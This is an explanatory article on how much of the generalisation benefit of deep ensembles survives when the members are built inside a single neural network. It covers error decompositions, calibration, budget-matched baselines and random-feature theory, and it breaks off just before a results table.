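# Ensembles inside a single neural network compared with deep ensembles: how much of the gain in generalisation survives

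## Why averaging networks helps, and what it means to do it inside one

A neural-network ensemble gives the same input to several predictors and outputs the average of their predictions. In the standard form, the *deep ensemble*, the predictors (its *members*) are separate networks of the same design. Averaging usually lowers the error on new data and makes the predicted probabilities more reliable, but training, storing and running five networks takes about five times as much compute and memory as one. A *single-model ensemble* is meant to get the same benefit from one network that makes several predictions for each input. How much of the benefit it keeps depends on why averaging works.

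### Networks, training and test error

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable *weights*, adds the products and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function to the next layer. The weights, and a smaller number of constants added to the sums, are the network's *parameters*. In an image classifier, the input is a grid of pixel values, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible label.

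Training starts from random weights. An algorithm runs labelled examples through the network, computes a *loss* (a number that is high when the predictions are bad) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times. Beigy (2024), in *Optimization and Regularization in deep networks*, describes this as treating the error as a function of the weights and moving towards its minimum. For a large network, this function has a great many low points, so two runs from different random starts end with different weights and somewhat different predictions.

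The error that matters is the error on examples not used in training, which Grosse calls generalisation error in *CSC321 Lecture 9*. Researchers estimate it by measuring the *test error*, the error on a held-out test set. A network can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still get test cases wrong. Networks trained from different random starts get partly different test cases wrong, so averaging their predictions can reduce the error.

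### Measures and datasets

*Accuracy* is the share of test cases in which the network gives the correct label the highest probability, whether that probability is 51% or 99%. *Log loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, averaged over the test cases. The loss on a single case is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply.

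*Calibration* is how closely a network's probabilities match how often its predictions are right. The usual measure is *expected calibration error*. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) computes it by sorting predictions into 15 equal bins according to the probability given to the chosen label. It takes the gap between average probability and accuracy in each bin, then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. A bin with an average probability of 95% and an accuracy of 90% has a gap of 0.05. A perfectly calibrated network can still be useless, such as one that always gives each of ten equally common labels a probability of 10%.

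*Distribution shift* is a difference between the test data and the training data, for example when the test images are blurred or come from a new source. It tends to reduce accuracy and worsen calibration.

Four image collections recur in this literature:

- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, with 10,000 of them reserved for testing.
- CIFAR-100 has the same format and size but 100 classes, which leaves only 500 training images for each.
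- ImageNet, in its common version, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.
- CIFAR-10-C is the CIFAR-10 test set after artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity.

### The deep ensemble

Neural network ensembles are older than modern deep learning. Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, tuned the design of their classifiers on held-out data, then showed that an ensemble of similar networks could reduce the remaining error. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) introduced the version now in general use in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They train several networks separately from different random weights, each on the whole training set in its own random order, and average the predicted probabilities. They recommend five networks by default.

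They also tried an older method of making the members differ, training each on its own random resample of the training data, but this made results worse. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and the harm to each member outweighed the benefit of the extra variety. Random initial weights and random ordering of the data already made the members differ enough.

On ImageNet their results improved with every network added, by less each time:

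| Networks averaged | Error rate (%) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.17 | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.46 | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.10 | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.68 | 0.789 |

A smaller, more recent test shows how much the benefit depends on the measure. Zamyatin and colleagues compared a single ResNet-18, a standard network design, with a deep ensemble of four. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 94.1% to 95.2%, log loss fell from 0.237 to 0.152, and expected calibration error fell from 0.034 to 0.007. The ensemble needed 44.71 million weights against 11.17 million, and 75 minutes of training against 15.

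In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for judging how far to trust a network's predictions. They caution that the advantage narrows once each single network is properly calibrated, and that common measures on ordinary test data overstate the gain unless the comparison controls for calibration. Rescaling one network's probabilities may therefore achieve some of that large fall in log loss with less computation. But rescaling doesn't change the ranking of the labels, so it cannot reproduce the ensemble's gain in accuracy.

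### Why the average has a lower error

A million identical networks hold no more information than one of them. From that remark Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, went on in 1994 to an exact formula for squared error. Let *y* be the correct value, *q*ᵢ the prediction of member *i*, and *q̄* the average prediction. Then

(*q̄* − *y*)² = mean of (*q*ᵢ − *y*)² − mean of (*q*ᵢ − *q̄*)²

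The ensemble's squared error equals the members' mean squared error minus their spread. To prove this, we can write each member's error *q*ᵢ − *y* as (*q*ᵢ − *q̄*) + (*q̄* − *y*) and square it. When we average over the members, the cross term disappears because deviations from an average sum to zero. The members' mean squared error is therefore their spread plus the ensemble's squared error.

Suppose the correct value is 10 and two members predict 8 and 13. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, with a mean of 6.5. The average prediction is 10.5, and each member is 2.5 away from it, so the spread is 2.5² = 6.25. The ensemble's squared error is 6.5 − 6.25 = 0.25, which equals (10.5 − 10)².

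Since the spread is never negative, the ensemble's error can never exceed the average error of its members. The ensemble can still do worse than its best member. If two members predict 10 and 14 and one of them is exactly right, their average of 12 is off by 2. This seldom matters in practice for deep ensembles, because their members are about equally good. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained ensembles of 100 networks to predict the warm and cool phases of the tropical Pacific, and the ensembles tended to outperform all of their members.

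The formula holds for any set of predictions, but it gives no hint of how much spread to expect. For that one needs the correlation between the members' errors. Suppose that each of *K* members has an error that averages zero over many cases, with variance *s*, and that the errors of any two members have correlation *r*. Squaring the average error gives *K* terms of expected size *s* and *K*(*K* − 1) cross terms of expected size *rs*, all divided by *K*². The variance of the average is therefore

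*s*(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*K*)

Lecturers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute teach the same result in terms of covariance. With four members and a correlation of 0.2, the fraction of squared error left after averaging is 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 0.4, a reduction of 60%. If the correlation is 0.9, the fraction left is 0.9 + 0.1/4 = 0.925, a reduction of only 7.5%, and adding more members hardly helps.

| Members | Error left when *r* = 0.2 | Error left when *r* = 0.9 |
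|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 95% |
| 4 | 40% | 92.5% |
| 10 | 28% | 91% |
| No limit | 20% | 90% |

Two members with a correlation of 0.2 do better than any number of equally good members with a correlation of 0.9.

The formula also accounts for the diminishing returns on ImageNet. It predicts a reduction of *s*(1 − *r*)(1 − 1/*K*), so whatever the correlation, two members should give 56% of the gain from ten, and five members 89%. The log losses measured by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give 54% and 88%, which is close given that the formula is for squared error rather than log loss.

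*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses the same kind of split for log loss, where the spread is the members' mean loss minus the ensemble's loss. When the members' predictions are close together, this spread closely approximates a variance and grows with the number of members in the same way, which explains the fit. If one averages the logarithms of the probabilities and rescales the result to sum to one, the spread is the members' average divergence from the pooled prediction, and one can compute it without knowing the correct answers. If one averages the probabilities themselves, as deep ensembles normally do, the improvement on a given case depends on which answer is correct. It still cannot be negative, because the negative logarithm is convex, which means that its value at an average is at most the average of its values.

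Accuracy has no such guarantee. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, prove exact decompositions for a wide family of losses that includes log loss but not the count of right and wrong answers. For accuracy, the effect of disagreement depends on how the correct labels are distributed. Suppose three members choose between two labels and give the correct one probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10. Two of the three are right, but the average is 0.40, so the ensemble is wrong, even though its log loss of 0.92 is better than the members' mean of 1.17. Over a whole test set, cases of the opposite kind are usually more common, so accuracy rises, though by less than the log loss would suggest.

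Wood and colleagues conclude from their decompositions that disagreement should be traded off against the quality of the members, not maximised. The failed experiment with resampled training data is an example of this trade-off. Krogh and Vedelsby saw something similar in a small test with five networks and 200 examples. They held back a different 40 examples from each network to make the networks differ, but the ensemble's error did not change.

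Averaging also does not reduce error that all the members share. The correlation formula omits this shared error because it is based on the assumption that errors average out to zero. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues account for it by dividing a typical member's avoidable loss into the spread, which averaging removes, and a remainder, which includes every mistake the members all share. If the design is too small for the task, every member falls short in a similar way, and comparing their predictions does not reveal the problem.

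Ensemble members' predictions tend to spread further apart under distribution shift. For the Brier score, a squared-error measure for probabilities, the ensemble's improvement over its average member on each input is exactly the variance of the members' probabilities. McAfee and Barnes found that this variance, and with it the benefit of averaging, grew as their simulated climate warmed away from the conditions of the training data. Averaging also helped more under shift in the ResNet-18 comparison by Zamyatin and colleagues. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, the four-network ensemble cut log loss from 2.545 to 1.682, about ten times the absolute reduction on clean images. Accuracy improved much less, from 55.8% to 57.5%.

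### One network, several members

An ensemble of *K* networks needs *K* times the resources of one. A single-model ensemble tries to fit several usefully different members into one network of ordinary size. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues listed such "implicit ensembles", whose members share parameters, among the directions for future work. A natural measure of success is the *share of the gain kept*, which is the single-model ensemble's improvement over one ordinary network divided by the deep ensemble's improvement over that same network. In the CIFAR-10 test the deep ensemble lowered log loss by 0.085, so a single-model ensemble that lowered it by 0.0425 would have kept half the gain. The ratio means little unless the single-model ensemble and the ordinary network have matching budgets.

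One way to build an ensemble inside a network is to give each member its own weights. The designer divides the network into *branches*, paths that each make their own prediction, and splits one network's parameters among them. Separate weights allow the members' errors to differ, so the correlation *r* can stay low. But each branch is smaller than the whole network and probably worse by itself, which raises *s* and any error that all the small branches share.

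The other route is to share most of the network's weights among the members and give each member only a small part of its own. Every member then has nearly the full capacity of the original network, so *s* need not rise much. But *r* may be high, because members that compute most things in the same way are likely to make the same mistakes. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the open question for networks with a common body as how much diversity is achievable "when all members share a feature representation".

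Many designs mix the two routes, with common early layers and separate later ones. The correlation formula gives a rough estimate of how much worse the individual members can be before their average does worse than the ordinary network. With four members, each could have up to 2.5 times that network's error variance at a correlation of 0.2, but only 1.08 times at a correlation of 0.9.

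## What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

A single-model ensemble may beat an ordinary network because its members correct each other's errors. It may also do better because it has more weights, was trained for longer or gives less overconfident probabilities. Separating these explanations requires several baselines and attention to how the networks were trained and scored.

### Four baselines

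Each baseline below is defined by its *parameter budget*, the total number of trainable weights summed over all members.

| Baseline | What a comparison with it shows |
|---|---|
| One ordinary network, from which the design started | Whether the design improves on that network at all |
| One larger network that spends the whole budget | Whether several members use the weights better than one network would |
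| A deep ensemble of full-size networks | How much there is to gain when the budget is no constraint |
| A deep ensemble of small networks that together fit the budget | Whether building the members into one network beats training them separately |

A fair comparison needs a larger network only if the design adds branches. If the design just rearranges the weights of the ordinary network, that network already uses the whole budget.

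Comparisons most often lack the baselines that match the budget. Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020), in *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, point out that researchers usually compare an ensemble with a single network of the same width as its members, which gives the ensemble several times as many weights. Laurent, Lafage and colleagues (2022), in *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation*, tested four single-model designs on CIFAR-10 against one ordinary network and a deep ensemble of four full-size ones. They had no single network with as many weights as the deep ensemble, so their table can't show how much of the deep ensemble's lead comes from size alone. They also had no deep ensemble of small networks, but their own design is close to one because its branches exchange nothing, so it can serve as that baseline for the other three designs.

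Some comparisons leave out even the full-size deep ensemble. BatchEnsemble is a popular design whose members share one set of weights, which each member rescales with a few numbers of its own. Zamyatin and colleagues wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet compared it systematically with deep ensembles. Laurent and colleagues had compared the two in 2022, but only as baselines for their own design.

### Dividing a budget among members

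In a dense layer, every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, so a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. Halving both the inputs and the units leaves 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights, a quarter as many. Four separate ensemble members, each with a layer of this smaller size, therefore have the same total number of weights in those layers as the original layer.

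Cutting the layer into four groups of 256 units instead, with each group taking input only from its own group in the layer before, removes three quarters of the weights. The widths still add up to 1,024, but each group has only 65,536 weights and the four together have 262,144, because the cut removes every connection between groups.

For the general rule, let the ordinary layer have width *W* and let each of *K* members have width *w*. The budgets are equal when *Kw*² = *W*², so

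*w* = *W*/√*K*

An ensemble with as many weights as a single network of width 1024 can have two members of width 724, four of width 512 or sixteen of width 256. With *K* members, each has 1/*K* of the single network's weights but 1/√*K* of its width.

Laurent and colleagues build in this correction, without which a comparison is unfair to the single-model ensemble. They multiply the layer's width *W* by a factor α before splitting it into *K* groups, which gives α²*W*²/*K* weights. With α = 1 the ensemble has only 1/*K* as many weights as the original layer, with α = √*K* it has the same number, and with α = *K* every member is as wide as the original network, as in a deep ensemble. *Hierarchical Light Transformer Ensembles for Multimodal Trajectory Forecasting* (2024) introduces a similar factor, because an ensemble made by grouping would otherwise shrink with every member added.

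The rule also holds for the convolutional layers of image classifiers, with channels in place of units. It is slightly off in the first and last layers, because a colour image's three channels and CIFAR-100's 100 classes stay fixed as the network gets narrower. A final layer from 1,024 units to 100 classes has 102,400 weights, but four members of width 512 have 204,800 in total, so the members must be a little narrower than *W*/√*K*. Chirkova and colleagues solve the exact quadratic equation for the width and round to the nearest whole number.

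### Weights, arithmetic, memory and time

The number of weights determines how much storage a network needs, but it is a poor guide to the arithmetic per prediction, the memory needed in training or the running time. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues observe in *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) that researchers commonly match the number of weights to make a comparison "fair", even when one model is much slower than the other.

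An ensemble inside a single network can add few weights but need much more computation and memory. Suppose twenty members share one dense layer of width 1,024, and each member first multiplies the 1,024 inputs by its own scaling factors. These factors add only 20,480 weights, or about 2%, but the layer has to run twenty times because each member gives it different inputs. Training also has to store the layer's outputs for every member until it has computed the weight updates.

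| Design | Weights | Multiplications per input | Outputs kept in training, per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of width 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |
| Four separate members of width 512 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 2,048 |
| Twenty members sharing a layer of width 1,024 | 1,069,056 | 20,992,000 | 20,480 |

In the tests by Laurent and colleagues, a four-member BatchEnsemble had about as many weights as a single ResNet-18 (11.21 million against 11.17 million), but it needed exactly as many multiply-and-add operations per image as four separate networks. That was 2.22 billion operations, against 0.56 billion for the single network.

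Sharing weights does not save much memory in training. Dehghani and colleagues explain that the stored outputs take up a large part of that memory, and sharing does not reduce their number. Separate networks can train one after another, so the computer only has to hold one at a time, whereas members that train jointly must all be in memory together.

Running time depends on the hardware as well as the arithmetic. Splitting a layer into groups reduces the arithmetic more than the running time, because current processors handle one large multiplication more efficiently than many small ones. Speed can also mean either *throughput* or *latency*, the wait for an answer. A machine that processes 100 images together in one second has a throughput of 100 images per second but a latency of one second. Spreading a deep ensemble over several machines can bring its latency close to that of a single member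 without reducing the total arithmetic.

Researchers can match methods on number of weights, arithmetic or running time, and the choice affects which method does better. Virtual neural networks, which Hurtik, Vajgl and colleagues (2026) assemble from shared blocks, had the same 0.54 million weights as an ordinary two-network ensemble in one test but took 53 milliseconds per batch of images, compared with 8 for the ensemble. Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models*, compare networks by arithmetic. Eight narrow networks reached the same 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as one network four times as wide, using 80 million operations instead of 150 million. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) matches running time. Its ensemble members are samples from a probability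 distribution over the weights, and on one small dataset each took about 12 times as long to produce as an ordinary network. It therefore compares 10 samples with 125 ordinary networks, and the samples still had about half the prediction error.

The size of the budget matters too, because a result at one budget may not hold at another. *Wisdom of Committees* (2020), which also compares models by the number of arithmetic operations they use, finds that ensembles do better than large single networks on ImageNet but worse than single networks when the budget is small.

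### Training and reporting

Researchers usually tune settings such as the learning rate for a single network and reuse them for every member of a deep ensemble. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) measured how much this hurts ensembles of language models. With the settings that were best for one model, they estimated that log loss would level off at 3.34 as the ensemble grew. When they tuned the settings for the ensemble, which included weakening the penalty on large weights, the estimate fell to 3.27. The new settings let each member overfit more, which is bad for a model on its own but leaves more error that averaging can remove.

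Chirkova and colleagues tuned their settings separately for each network size, which is more careful than most, but they tuned for single networks. They note that tuning for the whole ensemble would take an enormous amount of computation and might make the ensembles stronger. Reusing single-network settings therefore tends to understate how well a deep ensemble can perform. A single-model ensemble that its designers tuned as a whole then appears to keep more of the gain than it does.

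Unequal training time can have a similar effect. A *snapshot ensemble* saves copies of one network at intervals during a long training run and averages their predictions. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, found a case on CIFAR-10 where about 70 snapshots did as well as 100 separately trained networks. This was surprising because snapshots would be expected to be more alike than separate networks, and so less useful. They suspected that the separate networks had not trained for long enough. Stopping all training early would not solve the problem, as Dehghani and colleagues show with an example in which a short training schedule was ahead at first but ended with clearly lower accuracy than a long one.

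Some papers report only the best of several runs. Hurtik and colleagues give the best of ten for some tables and the best of five for others. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, the best of ten will on average be about 0.3 points above the mean, which is as large as many of the differences in this field. Using the same rule for every model doesn't fully solve the problem, because single networks usually vary more from run to run than ensembles do, so picking the best run raises their scores more. Reporting the mean and spread over several runs avoids this.

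### Correcting calibration first

Rescaling one network's probabilities may also provide some of an ensemble's gain in log loss. The usual method, *temperature scaling*, raises each predicted probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is a single positive number called the temperature, and then rescales the results to add up to one. With *T* = 2, probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the network's output scores that leaves its chosen labels unchanged.

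*T* is the value that minimises log loss on labelled examples that the network did not train on. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. If the set of examples is too small, the network may get every one of them right, and Mattei and Loureiro show that the best temperature is then zero, which turns every prediction into a certainty.

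Ashukha and colleagues argue that log losses are comparable only when each model's temperature is set to its best value, because otherwise almost any ranking is possible. In one of their tests, each member of a deep ensemble was given a different random crop of an ImageNet photograph. This made the log loss worse before temperature scaling and better after it. They also advise against ranking models by expected calibration error, since its estimation bias varies between models.

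Temperature scaling also affects the comparison with a larger network. In *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020) trained single networks of many sizes on CIFAR-100 and found that log loss fell steadily with network size only after temperature scaling. Without it, a comparison can therefore understate how well a large single network performs. They also found that even large ensembles need temperature scaling, and that it usually works slightly better when applied to each member's probabilities before averaging than to the average.

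CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no separate set of examples for choosing the temperature *T*, so Ashukha and colleagues split the test set in half at random, fit *T* on each half and measure log loss on the other. They do this five times and average the results. The method assumes both halves come from the same source, so a temperature fitted on clean images may be wrong for blurred ones.

### Two ways to state the result

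Log losses from different datasets are hard to compare, so Ashukha and colleagues propose the *deep ensemble equivalent*, the number of separately trained networks whose average would match a given method on corrected log loss. If one network has a loss of 0.200, and averages of two and three networks have losses of 0.170 and 0.160, then a method with a loss of 0.165 scores 2.5 because it falls midway between two and three networks. When Ashukha and colleagues scored a range of alternatives that take less compute to train than deep ensembles, many needed dozens of predictions per image to match only a few separate networks. The score cannot go below 1, so a method that does worse than a single network gets the same score as one that equals it.

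The *share of the gain kept* does make that distinction. Let *L*₁ be the loss of the ordinary network, *L*ₛ that of the single-model ensemble and *L*ₑ that of the deep ensemble. Then

share of the gain kept = (*L*₁ − *L*ₛ) / (*L*₁ − *L*ₑ)

A share of 1 means the single-model ensemble matches the deep ensemble, 0 means it is no better than one network, and a negative share means it is worse than one network. The same formula works for error rates. Kim and colleagues trained one language model to imitate an ensemble of eight and report, using a similar measure, that it kept 83% of the improvement.

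The share of a deep ensemble's gain that a method keeps depends on the number of networks in the ensemble, so the share is hard to interpret without that number. If the gain from *K* networks is proportional to 1 − 1/*K*, as the correlation formula predicts, a method equivalent to two networks keeps 0.5/0.75 = 67% of the gain from four networks but only 0.5/0.9 = 56% of the gain from ten.

The share of the gain that survives also depends on the measure. In the ResNet-18 results of Laurent and colleagues, Masksembles, in which each member uses a different fixed subset of one network's units, lowered log loss from 0.238 to 0.188. The deep ensemble reached 0.156, so Masksembles kept 61% of the gain. Its accuracy was 94.0%, the same as the ordinary network's, so it kept none of the accuracy gain. Its calibration error was much lower than the ordinary network's, at 0.009 against 0.035, which suggests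 that temperature scaling alone could have produced much of the reduction in log loss.

The share of the deep ensemble's gain that survives becomes unstable when that gain is small. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, Laurent and colleagues measured 95.4% accuracy for the ordinary network and 95.8% for the deep ensemble. BatchEnsemble reached 95.6% and their own design 96.2%, which gives shares of 50% and 200%. Had the ordinary network scored 0.2 percentage points higher, the shares would have been 0% and 300%.

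When the denominator is noisy and close to zero, the ratio can take almost any value, and its confidence interval is finite only if the denominator is clearly different from zero (Franz, 2007, *Ratios*). If it isn't, it is better to report the two gains separately. With several runs, it is better to average the losses before dividing, since a single run with a tiny denominator can dominate an average of ratios.

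### Reading a published comparison

- Which of the four baselines does it include, and do the small networks together really use the whole budget?
- Which cost did the researchers match, and how far apart are the others?
- Did the deep ensemble's members have suitable settings and enough training?
- Are the results averages over several runs, with their spread, or the best run?
- Did every model get temperature scaling before the researchers compared log loss?
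- How many networks are in the deep ensemble, and is its own gain clearly larger than the variation between runs?

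## What theory predicts when a fixed number of parameters is divided

The correlation formula doesn't show how much worse a member becomes when it has only a fraction of the weights. This is very hard to calculate for a realistic network, but it can be done for a simpler model, random-feature regression. There, one large model always does at least as well as several small ones with the same total number of parameters. A second line of theory, about networks that learn their own features, suggests almost the opposite.

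### Random-feature regression

A random-feature model is a network with one hidden layer whose units never change. Each unit computes a *feature* of the input, for example a randomly weighted sum of the pixels with negative totals set to zero. Training adjusts only the output weights, one per feature, so the number of features is also the number of trainable parameters. The output weights minimise

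squared error on the training examples + λ × sum of the squared output weights

The number λ is the *ridge penalty*. A larger λ keeps the output weights small, which makes the predictions smoother and less sensitive to noise in the training labels. Because the features are fixed, fitting the output weights is linear regression and has an exact solution.

Some real networks behave much the same way. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a "lazy" regime of very wide networks, in which the hidden layers hardly change during training. Such a network is close to a linear model with one fixed feature per weight.

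Suppose an ensemble has *K* members with *N* features each, so *M* = *KN* features in total. All members train on the same *P* examples and differ only in their random features.

### One large model against several small ones

Ruben, Chaudhry and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch from Random Feature Ensembles*, split the squared error of such a model into two parts. The *bias* is the error of the average prediction over all possible draws of the random features. The *variance* is the spread of individual models around that average. Since the members draw their features independently,

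ensemble error = bias² + variance/*K*

Any error that comes from the shared training examples is part of the bias.

The formula implies that adding members of the same size always helps. The no-free-lunch theorem covers the case where the total number of features, *M*, is fixed. If λ is optimal for each *K*, the error is lowest for one model with all *M* features and rises with every further division. An ensemble of smaller models can therefore match a larger model only if it has at least as many features in total.

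In their proof, Ruben and colleagues start with an ensemble at its best λ, pool all its features in a single model, and raise λ until the bias matches the ensemble's. They show that the pooled model's variance is then lower than the ensemble's variance/*K*. Choosing the best λ for the pooled model can only improve it further.

A small illustrative calculation shows why pooling wins. With unlimited training data, and λ adjusted to hold the bias constant, their formulas give each member a variance of

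*c*/(*N* − *d*)

where *c* and *d* don't depend on *N*. The number *d* is roughly how many independent patterns in the data a member captures. Averaging *K* members gives *c*/(*M* − *Kd*), because each member needs its own features to capture the same patterns. With *M* = 1,000 and *d* = 50, the results are:

| Members | Features per member | *M* − *Kd* | Variance after averaging, relative to one model |
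|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 950 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 500 | 900 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 200 | 750 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 100 | 500 | 1.90 |

Retuning λ for the ten members would recover some of this loss but increase the bias, and by the theorem it could never recover all of the loss. If each member has fewer than 50 features, the bias must rise whatever the value of λ, because a member that small cannot capture 50 patterns. Averaging the members does not reduce this bias.

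The theorem assumes that the features behave statistically like Gaussian random numbers, and its error formula is an approximation that improves as *N* and *P* grow. Ruben and colleagues checked it on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, with things people can ride (horses, trucks) in one class and things they can't (frogs, cats) in the other. With 1,024 features in total, the squared error at the best λ rose whenever they divided the features further. The rate of wrong labels behaved similarly.

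But the loss can be very small. When λ is small and each member has many more features than there are training examples, *K* and *N* affect the error almost entirely through the total number of features, *KN*. In the CIFAR-10 test, dividing the features hurt performance appreciably only when each member had about as many features as there were training examples, or fewer. With 100 examples, 1,024 features could be divided among roughly ten members before reaching that point.

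For members with far fewer features than examples, Ruben and colleagues calculated how the error falls as the budget grows. Let the size of each member grow as *M* to the power *g* and the number of members as *M* to the power 1 − *g*. At *g* = 1 all new features go into widening the existing members, and at *g* = 0 they all go into new members. Then

- bias² falls as *M* to the power −2*ag* × min(*b*, 1)
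- variance/*K* falls as *M* to the power −(1 − *g* + 2*ag* × min(*b*, ½))

Here *a* measures how quickly strength declines from the strongest pattern the features capture to the weakest. A high *b* means the correct answers depend mostly on the strong patterns, which makes the task easy. In the long run, the term that falls more slowly determines the error.

For hard tasks, where *b* is below ½, that term is always the bias, and its exponent is proportional to *g*. Both image tasks in the paper are hard. For handwritten digits (MNIST, divided into 0–4 and 5–9), the estimates are *a* = 1.46 and *b* = 0.14. A hundred times as many features would then cut the error to about 15% of its original value if they all went into width, but only to 39% at *g* = ½. For an easy task with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 1.2, the error of a single growing model falls with an exponent of 1.5. At *g* = 0.4, where most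 of the growth comes from new members, the exponent is still 1.2.

### Members with more features than training examples

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied the case where division does little harm. A model is *overparameterised* if it has more features than training examples, which lets it fit every example exactly. They set λ to zero and used the exact fit with the smallest output weights, which gradient descent also finds when it starts from zero.

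They proved that an infinite ensemble of such models makes the same prediction on every input as a single model with infinitely many features. This is because each member's features at a new input are the sum of a part that follows from their values at the training inputs and a remainder. The first part contributes exactly the single model's prediction, whichever features the member drew. The remainder contributes a random error that averages to zero over all draws.

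The proof requires that the features are drawn independently without extreme values, and that they are rich enough to fit the training examples. The features don't have to be Gaussian. ReLU units, which set negative inputs to zero, can violate the second condition, but arbitrarily close smooth approximations satisfy it.

The two predictors give the same output on every input, including under distribution shift, so the infinite ensemble can't be more robust than the wide model. Disagreement among members measures how much a member's prediction would be expected to change if that member became infinitely wide, which need not match the prediction's uncertainty in any usual statistical sense.

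With a finite budget the agreement is only approximate. For Gaussian features, Dern and colleagues give a member's variance as proportional to 1/(*N* − *P* − 1), the same form as in the illustration above, but with *P* as the number of training examples instead of patterns. Their simulations often used 12 examples and 200 features per member. By this formula, the average of ten such members would have about 6% more variance than one model with 2,000 features. Dern and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between the two predictors, but it contains a term that doesn't shrink as the members get wider. The evidence for near-equality at a finite budget is therefore mainly the variance formula and the simulations.

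A small ridge penalty changes little, because the gap between the infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide model grows at most in proportion to λ. But when members have fewer features than examples, an infinite ensemble of them behaves like a single model with a ridge penalty, even if the members have no penalty themselves. The size of the members determines how strong that penalty is. Averaging small models can therefore beat one large model that has no penalty and overfits, but it can't beat a large model with the right penalty, as the no-free-lunch theorem shows.

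Dern and colleagues looked for the same pattern in small neural networks trained on 12,000 records of Californian house prices. From a width of about 80, where the networks became overparameterised, large ensembles made predictions much closer to those of one large network, and ensembles and single networks of equal total size had about the same error. Two large ensembles trained from different starts made more similar errors than two large single networks did, although the theory predicts that both kinds of model should vary equally. Dern and colleagues suspect that large single networks train less stably, but did not investigate.

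### Networks that learn different features

In random-feature regression, a model can always use more features. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, argue that real networks gain from averaging for a different reason. A network can recognise a car by its headlights, wheels or windows. Most photographs of cars show several of these, so a network that has learned only one can still classify most of its training images. Allen-Zhu and Li call data with several such features *multi-view*.

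Their simplest example has two classes with two features each. Of the images, 80% contain both features of the correct class, 10% contain only the first, and 10% contain only the second. A network trained from random weights soon learns one feature per class, and which one depends on its starting weights. That feature is enough to classify 90% of the training images correctly. Images that the network already classifies confidently contribute almost nothing to further weight changes, and the remaining 10% are too few for it to learn the other feature. Instead, it memorises those images using irrelevant details. Its training accuracy reaches 100%, but its test accuracy stays at 90%.

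Another network has an even chance of learning the other feature. If only one member of the ensemble needs to have learned a feature, the expected test error is 10% for one network, 5% for two and 1.25% for four.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for two-layer convolutional networks when there are many classes. Let μ be the share of images in which only one feature of the correct class is clearly present. A single network has a test error between 0.49μ and 0.51μ, while an ensemble of a modest number of networks has a test error of at most 0.001μ.

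The theorem's result for single networks holds over a wide range of widths, up to as many hidden units per class as there are classes, but the ensemble needs only narrow members. With enough classes, an ensemble can therefore have fewer weights in total than one wide network and still have a far lower error. In principle, two hidden units per class are enough for a perfect classifier, so the single network fails because of how it trains rather than its size.

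Two experiments support the idea that image data contain several views. In the first, ten separately trained ResNet-34 networks relied on different parts of the same car photographs. In the second, on CIFAR-100, Allen-Zhu and Li trained new networks on the output of a middle layer of a trained network. When each new network received only an eighth of the 128 channels, its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 74.9%, but the ensemble's accuracy hardly changed (81.8% and 81.7%). The channels evidently contain redundant information, which an ensemble can combine. However, this test limited each network's input, so it doesn't show that networks rely on different views when all the views are available.

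If the advantage came just from having more weights, training all the members together should work at least as well as training them separately. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by adding up the outputs of up to ten networks and training the sum as one model. They also trained a single network to reproduce the ensemble's probabilities, a technique called *distillation*. The accuracies on CIFAR-100 were as follows (the last number in a network's name is its width factor):

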